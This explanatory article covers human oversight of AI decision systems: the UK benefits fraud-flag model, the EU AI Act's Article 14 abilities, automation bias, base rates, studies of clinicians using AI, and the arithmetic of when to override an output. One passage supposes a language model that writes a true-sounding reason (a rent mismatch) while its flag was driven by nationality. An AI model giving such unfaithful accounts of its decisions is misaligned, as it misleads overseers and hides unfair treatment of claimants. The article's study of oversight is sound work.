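# Reading, overriding and stopping AI systems: what human overseers must do and what they can do

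## What a human overseer is asked to do

Human oversight of an AI system means a person watches the system while it is in use and steps in when it goes wrong. Welfare offices, hospitals, lenders and robotaxi companies rely on it in some form, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses the law classes as high-risk. The person's task ranges from setting aside a single score to switching off a whole service.

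One example of a human overseer is a benefits officer at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives, and a machine learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model refers high-risk requests to an officer, who reviews all the available information and approves or declines the advance before any money goes out. If the claimant's circumstances check out, the officer pays the advance despite the flag.

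The officer's judgement matters because the flag is weak evidence. DWP says the model is about three times better at finding fraud than random selection. But the department estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances each year, or 7.5 per cent. If the share of fraudulent requests is similar, fewer than a quarter of the requests the model flags are fraudulent. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), that staff had rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

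This is a check before payment, not a criminal inquiry. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told an MP in October 2026 that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later it was testing another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026).

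A system's *output* is whatever it produces for a case, such as a score, label, recommendation, text or action. Here, it is the fraud probability and the referral that follows from it. The *provider* is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. DWP lists no outside supplier for its model, so it is both, whereas a hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is only a deployer. The *overseer* is the person the deployer assigns to monitor the system in use and intervene when needed.

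In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, working to define human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which presents the framework from that seminar, defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. A shorter definition from the same seminar, in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?*, adds that the overseer must be systematically prepared for the role and must monitor "consciously".

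The officer fits this only in part. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the officer sees no risk rating and is not told that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a random control group. This keeps the officer's judgement independent, but an officer who does not know a model is involved cannot consciously monitor it. The officer corrects the model's mistakes one by one and has no way to notice a pattern in them. The department's analysts can look for patterns, and they found that the model flagged some age groups and non-UK nationals more often, although those flags were no more likely to be right. The department decided to retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues call the analysts' kind of work systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight of single outputs.

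### In the loop and on the loop

A human is *in the loop* when each decision needs that person's action before it takes effect, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where human feedback trains the model.

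*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test based on what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, a decision takes effect only if the person approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, it takes effect unless the person stops it. The benefits officer is in the loop, so a flagged claimant gets no advance while the officer is away. If the model instead declined requests by itself and the officer had an hour to object, a longer absence would let the refusal stand. An older scale of automation levels places approval and a veto window just one step apart, which hides this change in the default.

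A service can contain more than one arrangement. DWP pays requests automatically if no fraud control flags them, so no human is in the loop for those. A fraudulent request that no control flags reaches an officer only if it falls into the random sample.

Baum and Laux do not consider the gate the safer design, because a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They define oversight as an on-the-loop role, because the overseer corrects a process from outside it. In practice, one person often holds both roles. A doctor who makes a diagnosis with the help of AI suggestions is both the user and the overseer, as Schloss Dagstuhl points out, whereas a robotaxi has no decision-maker on board and a control centre oversees several cars. The doctor is close to the case but has less critical distance. Control centre staff have that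 distance, but they struggle to work out quickly what is happening around a car they cannot see directly.

### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14 of the AI Act spells out what the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. The duty is one of design: the system has to reach the deployer in a form that enables the assigned people to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. In plain words, the overseer must be able to:

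- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to spot and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever tools exist for that;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
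- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stopped system is in a safe state when it and its surroundings no longer create the hazard and stopping it has not caused a new one.

For a benefits officer, (a) would mean knowing which kinds of claim the model handles badly, and (c) would mean knowing that "high risk" is a probability and not a finding of fraud. The AI Act does not govern a British department's domestic work, but the comparison shows that the five abilities can conflict, because DWP's blind referrals give up the officer's (a) and (c) to deal with (b). The article sets no numerical standard for any of the abilities, such as a share of errors that an overseer has to catch.

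### Four acts that are easy to confuse

Items (d) and (e) pack several acts into two sentences, and permission to do one of them is not permission to do the rest.

*Not using the system* means that the officer handles a case by ordinary means, perhaps because the system was never built for that kind of case. *Disregarding an output* means that the officer has the output but gives it no weight in that one case. *Overriding* it means putting a different result in its place. *Reversing a decision* means undoing it after it has taken effect. *Halting* interrupts the system for every case at once.

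| Act | Information it needs | Authority it needs | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | The system's known limits, and enough about the case to see that it falls outside them | Freedom to choose another method | Staff hours to do the work by hand |
| Disregarding one output | Evidence about the case that does not come from the system | Explicit permission to depart from the output | Enough minutes per case, before the decision takes effect |
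| Reversing a decision | A record of the decision, its grounds and its consequences so far | Power to reopen a closed case | Less urgent for the reviewer, but harm can grow with delay |
| Halting the system | Signs of a fault that goes beyond one case, or of serious danger in this one, and knowledge of what a stop will do | Power over the whole service | Seconds in a vehicle, perhaps hours in an office |

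The information an overseer needs differs most between disregarding an output and halting the system. An officer who finds that a claimant flagged for fraud is honest has good reason to disregard the flag, but one such error doesn't justify stopping the DWP model, which will flag some honest people even when it works well. Repeated wrong flags in one age group might be a reason to stop it, but an officer who sees a few files a day may never notice the pattern.

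Different people also tend to hold the power to override an output and the power to stop the system. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the radiologist changes the AI-generated report for one patient, while the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions. A radiologist who sees three bad reports in a morning therefore needs a quick way to reach the clinical lead as well as an edit button. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both powers in a self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Its items include a task description that states the power to override, a cap on each operator's workload per shift, and a formal "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without reprisal.

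Written authority to override a system can still have little effect in practice. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Polish employment offices where advisers had the formal right to override an algorithm's sorting of job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. The EDPS also says that overseers must intend to protect the people affected, a condition the table leaves out. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, could in theory override the notices, but management wanted volume, and many employees processed them without proper review.

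Reversing a decision rarely undoes all its effects. To reverse a wrongly paid advance, DWP has to recover the money from the claimant as a debt. A claimant whom an officer wrongly turns down can appeal or apply again, but goes without the money in the meantime. An appeals process is also probably not a substitute for an overseer under the AI Act. In the seminar report *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counts re-examination after a complaint as one of many kinds of human involvement, but reads the Act's concept of oversight more narrowly, as intervention while the system is in use.

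Stopping the model raises its own problem, because claims keep coming in. DWP would have to pay advances without this check or find another way to do it, such as the face-to-face appointments it once required of every claimant. Seminar participants ran into the same problem when they discussed job-matching software, and Langer and colleagues list as an open challenge what a "safe state" means for systems that do not run in real time.

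### Three aims, each harder than the one before

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three "increasingly demanding" ways in which oversight can reduce harm: handover, error detection and synergy.

In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They must be aware enough of the situation to take control safely. In the favourable case, the system raises an alert, so the overseer does not have to discover the problem. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that detects a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared, and passes the case to an official. It also warns that many systems cannot reliably detect when they have reached their limits. The ranking of handover as the easy task is based more on judgement than on speed, and a driver with two seconds to take the wheel would find it hard.

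In error detection, the overseer gets no alert. They have to find wrong outputs that look much like the right ones and decide whether to override them. This can fail because the error leaves no visible trace, because the overseer lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because the available intervention doesn't fix it.

Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires the overseer to catch wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, which Gaube and colleagues call appropriate reliance. Two rates describe it. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the *wrong-override rate* is the share of correct outputs overridden. Both are needed because an overseer who overrode everything would have a perfect catch rate.

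Some made-up numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. An overseer with a catch rate of 60 per cent repairs 30 of the 50 errors. If the same overseer has a wrong-override rate of 4 per cent, that spoils 38 of the 950 correct answers. The pair finishes with 942 right, which is worse than the system alone, even though the overseer caught most of its mistakes. In general, for a system with accuracy *a*, the overseer adds accuracy only if

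(1 − *a*) × catch rate > *a* × wrong-override rate.

When a system is 95 per cent accurate, an overseer improves on its accuracy only if the catch rate is more than 19 times the wrong-override rate, and the required ratio rises as the system improves. For synergy, the pair must also beat the person working alone. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. If missing a brain haemorrhage does far more harm than taking a second look at a healthy scan, an overseer can lower overall accuracy and still reduce harm.

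### Automation bias and its opposite

Overseers catch fewer errors because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS describes a person who accepts an output as valid primarily because an automated system made it, so that the decision becomes in effect automated. The way people decide under pressure explains this better than laziness does. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), which discusses fraud examiners at US agencies, treats over-reliance on an AI risk score as predictable for that reason, and therefore as something to design for.

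The opposite tendency, often called under-reliance or algorithm aversion, is to reject good outputs, which raises the wrong-override rate. An officer who knows that the flags come from a model and has just seen ten false alarms in a row may approve the eleventh flagged request even though the file contains evidence of fraud.

Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. A deployer that follows its wording closely might train staff to distrust the system, and they could then override more of its outputs, both right and wrong. If the deployer measured only the share of wrong outputs that staff caught, it would see this as progress.

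## Reading an AI output correctly

An officer who receives a fraud flag wants to know how likely the claim is to be fraudulent, but neither the flag nor most of the figures an AI system can display give that probability.

### Scores, thresholds, probabilities and confidence

A *score* ranks cases. A claim that scores 80 ranks as more suspicious than one that scores 40, but it need not be twice as likely to be fraudulent. The officer also can't tell from the score alone how many claims that score 80 turn out to be fraud.

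The system flags every claim that scores above a cut-off, called the *threshold*, and lets the rest through. The officer then can't tell a claim just above the threshold from one far above it. *Sensitivity* is the share of fraudulent claims that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of honest claims that it lets through. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) explain in *AI adoption by human experts* that a policymaker may choose a low threshold on purpose when a missed case is worse than a false alarm. An overseer who doesn't know about that choice may mistake frequent false alarms for a fault in the system.

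*Calibrated probabilities* match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 70 in 100 of the claims that a system rates as 70 per cent likely to be fraudulent turn out to be fraudulent. Calibration is useful but limited. If 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent, a model that assigns 2 per cent to every claim is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying the fraudulent ones. A model can also be calibrated overall while its probabilities are too high for one age group and too low for another.

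A *confidence figure* is a number that an AI system attaches to its own answer, and it may not be a real probability that the answer is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for answers and confidence figures on questions that ranged from factual knowledge to spotting deception. The figures had much the same spread for wrong answers as for right ones. When the researchers used confidence to decide which questions to hand to people, accuracy rose only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. They had calibrated the figures first, but their method keeps the figures in the same order, so it can't separate a right answer from a wrong one with the same confidence.

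These figures also rarely show that a case lies outside what the system can handle. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes a radiologist as saying, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

### The same flag at two fraud rates

A system might flag 80 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones. If 200 of 10,000 claims (2 per cent) are fraudulent, it produces 160 true flags and 490 false ones, so about 25 per cent of its flags are right. If 10 per cent of the claims are fraudulent, the same system with the same threshold produces 800 true flags and 450 false ones, so 64 per cent are right.

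| Share of claims that are fraudulent | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Fraud among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |

The share of fraudulent claims in the whole pool is the *base rate*, and nobody can interpret a flag without it. People often hear that a system "catches 80 per cent of fraud" and wrongly conclude that 80 per cent of its flags are right. A provider's test results can mislead in the same way. If the provider tested this system on a set of claims of which half were fraudulent, 94 per cent of the flags in the test would be right, but in practice the officer would still face three false flags for every true one.

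Bayes' rule gives the same answers in a form that helps with the experiments below. It works with odds, the chance that something is true against the chance that it is not:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. Here it is 80 ÷ 5 = 16, meaning that a flag is 16 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. At a 2 per cent base rate, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 16 to 49, a probability of about 25 per cent. Whether the overseer should then refuse the advance or override the flag depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

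### Radiologists and an AI more accurate than most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well professionals use a probability once they have it. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They varied whether the radiologist saw an AI model's probabilities for each condition and, separately, whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

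The AI agreed with that standard better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their own probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3 per cent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The average showed no change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The predictions helped when the AI was nearly certain that a condition was absent, and did harm when it gave the condition an intermediate probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident that the condition was absent. The predictions did contain useful information, since a statistically ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's would have outperformed 86 per cent of the radiologists.

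To find out what went wrong, the researchers estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each kind of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight a perfect reasoner would. This underweighting, the reverse of automation bias, wastes information. But Agarwal and colleagues show that it can't by itself make anyone worse off, because a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight still adjusts their assessment in the right direction.

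The harm arose instead because the radiologists mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same image.

For example, suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a certain shadow is three times as common on the X-rays of those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should multiply the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance of the condition. The AI then flags the image, and its flags are also three times as common among patients with the condition. If the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its flag adds no information and the probability is still 25 per cent. A radiologist who counts the flag as new evidence multiplies by 3 again and gets 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. Giving the AI a weight of only 0.26 would reduce this overestimate to about 31 per cent.

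The same error can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate of a condition is 10 per cent, but it is 25 per cent among patients whose X-rays show a certain shadow. For one such patient, the AI gives a calibrated probability of 15 per cent instead of a flag. Because 15 per cent is above the base rate, a radiologist who treats it as evidence separate from the shadow raises the estimate from 25 to about 35 per cent. But if the AI has already taken the shadow into account, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 15 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the two methods would move the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions in 22.5 per cent of assessments, and in those cases the AI's predictions made radiologists less accurate.

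The model in this experiment dates from 2019, and today's systems read images better. A better model would not fix either error, because both come from how people combine its output with what they already know. Underweighting its output would do more harm, because people would waste more information. The researchers leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

### The same accuracy under an AI label

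In their Danish survey experiment, Huang and colleagues varied the source of a test result but not its accuracy. At the end of 2025, they asked 372 primary care physicians to judge six fictional patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated the probability again. They were randomly assigned to see results from either a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely, or a hypothetical AI tool. Both had a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent, so with either one, a positive result should have doubled the odds of infection and a negative result should have cut them to a third.

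Physicians changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average in response to the dipstick, and by 41 per cent less in response to the AI tool. Most of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the tool. About a third of the AI group changed their estimate by less than three points in most cases, compared with 7 per cent of the dipstick group. These physicians in the AI group tended to say they did not trust the tool or could not see how it worked. The dipstick was familiar and the tool was new, so unfamiliarity, as well as the word "AI", probably contributed to the 41 per cent difference.

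Physicians who did use the tool still gave its negative results too little weight. With these rates, a negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, which the physicians took into account with the dipstick but not with the AI. For a patient with a 50 per cent chance of infection, a negative result should lower the estimate to 25 per cent, but the average weight physicians gave the AI's negative results would lower it only to about 35 per cent. As a result, physicians were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative result from the AI than after one from a dipstick.

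Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Medical students learn as a rule of thumb that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules a condition out, and they learn this specifically for this dipstick. No one had taught them a rule like this for the AI tool, and printing its sensitivity and specificity did not make up for that.

The Danish physicians also counted the same evidence twice. In a further round, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. The researchers told some of them, and reminded them on every screen, that the AI had already used the dipstick result. These physicians should have moved their estimates by 7.3 points less than those who were told that the two results were separate, but they moved them by about the same amount. In low-risk patients, adding a positive dipstick result that the AI had already used almost doubled antibiotic prescriptions.

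### Whether explanations help people find errors

Developers add explanations to AI outputs partly so that a person can spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 provided little evidence that this works.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of explanation, highlighting the relevant words and writing out reasons. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label, sometimes with one or both kinds of explanation. The label was wrong in 4 of every 20 cases. The figures below are the shares of these wrongly labelled cases that people judged correctly.

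| What people saw | Tutors | Online panel |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 48% | 46% |
| Label only | 34% | 25% |
| Label and highlights | 35% | 21% |
| Label and written reasons | 25% | 20% |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 28% | 16% |

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow a wrong label, while highlights had no significant effect. Neither changed overall accuracy. With written reasons, people also rejected fewer correct labels, which offset the added errors. Both types of explanation slowed people down, from an average of 6 or 7 seconds per case with a label alone to between 10 and 13 seconds.

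Clinicians like highlights, which in medical imaging are usually heatmaps over the scan. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies and found that heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was much less clear. Explanations that showed similar past cases or named medical concepts did better in several studies, although the reviewers call the evidence methodologically fragile.

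A heatmap may mark surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists these among the features that models pick up because they happen to occur with disease in the training data. A clinician who notices that the map marks staples has found a real fault. But some heatmaps depend little on the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* describes a test in which researchers scramble the model's parameters and redraw the map. If the map looks much the same, it can hardly show what the model learned.

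In other experiments, written reasons were no better at helping people spot errors. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were right, but the 5.3-point rise when they were wrong was not statistically significant. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people shown a wrong prediction were right 33.67 per cent of the time both before and after reading the explanation.

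Displaying an AI's uncertainty does not always make people more careful, though in principle it should help them see when to look harder. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some of them received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, with or without an explanation and uncertainty cues. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said yes, and this effect was largest in the group that also got the explanation and cues. People who got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

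*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises older research on uncertainty, which found similar results. Confidence scores made people accept high-confidence recommendations more often, but decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence. A warning that the AI is unsure therefore helps only if the overseer can judge those cases better than the AI can.

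The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, however, cites an earlier study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. It reanalyses past experiments to examine whether an explanation adds information that the person lacks. Explanations could add information when people were trying to detect deceptive text, and people did better with them. They added almost nothing to what readers could see for themselves when judging whether a review was positive or negative. The deception result needs caution, because people also improved when the software highlighted words at random. Perhaps any highlighting made them read more closely.

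People may also skip the explanation entirely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would read all of them in detail, but found that they did not.

### Fluent text and stated reasons

A language model wrote the reasons in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Such reasons raise a problem that a score does not, because the model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer. The explanation can be clear, sensible and even true without describing how the model reached its answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that most explanation methods, including plain-language rationales, make a system appear more interpretable than it is.

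Suppose a language model sorts requests for benefit advances and writes that it flagged one because the stated rent doesn't match the tenancy agreement. The officer can check the agreement. If the rents differ, that is evidence about the claim, but it doesn't show that the mismatch caused the flag. The claimant's nationality could have caused it, and the model could then have produced a true sentence about the rent. So a stated reason can point the officer to something in the file, but it can't show that the system treated the claimant fairly. To find that out, someone has to compare flags across many claims, as DWP's analysts did.

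*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also calls it plausible but untested that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. Making the model hedge may not fix this. In the older research that *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* covers, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but didn't help them tell right ones from wrong ones.

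Consistency is another poor guide to whether an output is correct. Earlier work cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people respond more to whether a model's answers agree with each other than to whether they are correct, so they could trust a model that repeats the same mistake. An AI's agreement with the overseer can also mislead. In the quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed correct AI advice 64.5 per cent of the time when one AI confirmed their wrong answer.

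### What overseers need on screen and in training

The most useful addition to a flag is probably a count from the deployer's own recent cases, such as "160 of the last 650 flagged claims were fraudulent". The screen should also show how much fraud turns up among unflagged claims, which the deployer can learn only by checking a random sample of them. According to Huang and colleagues, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk medical AI to disclose performance characteristics. But only the deployer knows the base rate in its office, and must update the count when that rate changes.

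Overseers also need to know which evidence the system has already used, so that they don't count it twice. The Danish physicians ignored a reminder about this on every screen, so the tool's design may have to prevent double counting. Huang and colleagues suggest two options. One is to fold all the evidence into the AI's result and hide the parts, which prevents double counting but leaves the overseer with little to check the result against. The other is to build the tool only from information that the physician doesn't have. This seems better for oversight, because the physician's own evidence remains a separate check.

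Explanation alone achieves little in training. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study received instructions, saw fifty example cases with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test first, but they still made both errors. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people judged which colour of dots was most common with help from an AI whose confidence figures were too high, too low or reversed, and over time they learned to correct for all three. A benefits officer rarely finds out quickly which claimants were honest, so a deployer would have to build such practice from closed cases with known outcomes. The wording of the briefing may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* compared students who were told that an AI was "20% wrong" with others who were told "80% correct" or nothing. According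 to the paper's title, the warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people took on.

Misreadings are hard to detect from the final decision alone, because an overseer can misread the output and still decide correctly. They are easier to detect if the overseer records a probability before and after seeing the output, as the Danish physicians did. If the estimate never changes, the overseer is ignoring the system. If it changes equally after strong and weak results, they are reading only the direction of the output. If it jumps after a second result that repeats the first, this suggests they are counting the same evidence twice.

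Rising confidence is a further sign if it occurs whether or not the system is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5 per cent of cases correctly when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40 per cent when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when they used the AI, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and their confidence was unrelated to whether its suggestion was correct.

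## Deciding whether to override an output

An officer who reads a fraud flag correctly knows that, at a 2 per cent base rate, only about one flag in four is right. The officer must still pay or refuse the advance, and will rarely be certain which is correct. The officer therefore needs to know how likely an error must be before an override is worth the risk.

### How likely an error has to be

Call the chance that the output is wrong *p*. Let C_o be the cost of overriding a correct output and C_m the cost of letting a wrong one stand. An override does harm only if the output was correct, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_o. Letting the output stand does harm only if it was wrong, at an expected cost of *p* × C_m. Overriding is the better choice when *p* × C_m is larger than (1 − *p*) × C_o, which rearranges to

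*p* > C_o / (C_o + C_m).

If a missed error and an unnecessary override are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If missing a brain haemorrhage is ten times as bad as taking an unnecessary second look at a scan (C_m = 10C_o), the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A radiologist who sees a 15 per cent chance that the AI has missed a haemorrhage should then override the all-clear, even though it is probably right. Most overrides this close to the threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, and a manager who treats each one as a mistake will teach staff to override too little.

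For the benefits officer, overriding the flag means paying the claim. C_o is the harm of paying a fraudulent claim, and C_m is the harm of refusing an honest one. If the officer knows nothing about the claim beyond the flag, the chance that the flag is wrong is about 75 per cent. The officer should therefore pay unless a fraudulent payment does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The deployer should set the ratio of C_o to C_m, because officers with different views about hardship would otherwise treat identical claims differently.

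The rule assumes that the overseer has to decide now, but phoning the claimant first often does less harm than either mistake. It also assumes that an override replaces a wrong answer with the right one. That holds for a yes-or-no output, but a doctor who rejects one of six possible diagnoses may pick another wrong one. If the replacement is right only half the time, an override prevents half as much harm, and the 9 per cent threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

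The same rule can tell an overseer how strong the evidence against an output has to be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which treats the checking of AI-assisted work as a detection task, gives it as a likelihood ratio. In terms of the two costs,

likelihood ratio needed = (share of outputs correct ÷ share wrong) × (C_o ÷ C_m).

For a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, the first fraction is 19. If missing an error and overriding a correct output are equally bad, an override needs evidence that is more than 19 times as common with wrong outputs as with correct ones. If missing an error is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1.9. At 99 per cent accuracy, the two thresholds are 99 and 9.9, so a doubt that once justified an override may not justify one after the provider improves the system.

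### Better judgement or greater suspicion

Over many cases, an overseer's decisions produce a catch rate, *H*, and a wrong-override rate, *F*. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, uses these two rates to measure separately how well a person distinguishes wrong outputs from correct ones and how readily that person overrides. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

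In a simple model, every output gives the overseer some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The overseer overrides an output whenever the doubt exceeds a certain level.

*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two groups are. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between their averages, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones at all. The *criterion*, c, gives the position of the line. At zero it lies midway between the two averages. A positive c means that the overseer needs a lot of doubt before overriding, and a negative c means that a little is enough. The formulas are

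d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1.

An overseer who becomes more suspicious overrides more outputs, both wrong and right, so *H* and *F* both rise. If the overseer instead gets better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, *H* can rise without *F*. Either change can raise the catch rate, so we can't tell from *H* alone which one happened.

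### A thousand outputs

The earlier system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right, and its overseer has a catch rate of 60 per cent. If the wrong-override rate were 10 per cent instead of 4, the overseer would still correct 30 of the 50 wrong outputs but would spoil 95 of the 950 correct ones. That would leave 20 missed errors and 95 new ones, raising the total from 50 to 115. These rates are invented, but a deployer can measure its own by planting known errors in the work.

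The overseer still does more good than harm if the 30 repaired errors would have done more harm than the 95 new ones do. This requires 30 × C_m to exceed 95 × C_o, so a missed error must be more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a bad override. Overseers can pass this test on average and still override too much, because their best overrides can make up for others that do more harm than good.

The count treats every override of a correct output as an error, but in many offices some of these overrides don't lead to one. If a colleague reviews each override and restores half of the correct outputs, the new errors fall to about 48 and the required ratio to about 1.6. If an override only triggers a second look that always reaches the right answer, overriding a correct output wastes time but causes no error.

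In signal detection terms, this overseer has a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.51. The table compares this overseer with three others on the same 1,000 outputs. In the last column, each missed error counts as ten units of harm and each bad override as one.

| | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | d′ | c | Errors left | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | – | – | – | – | 50 | 500 |
| Overseer in the example | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 115 | 295 |
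| Same judgement, more suspicious | 84% | 30% | 1.5 | −0.2 | 293 | 365 |
| Same judgement, less suspicious | 30% | 2% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 54 | 369 |
| Better judgement, more suspicious | 90% | 11.6% | 2.5 | 0.0 | 115 | 160 |

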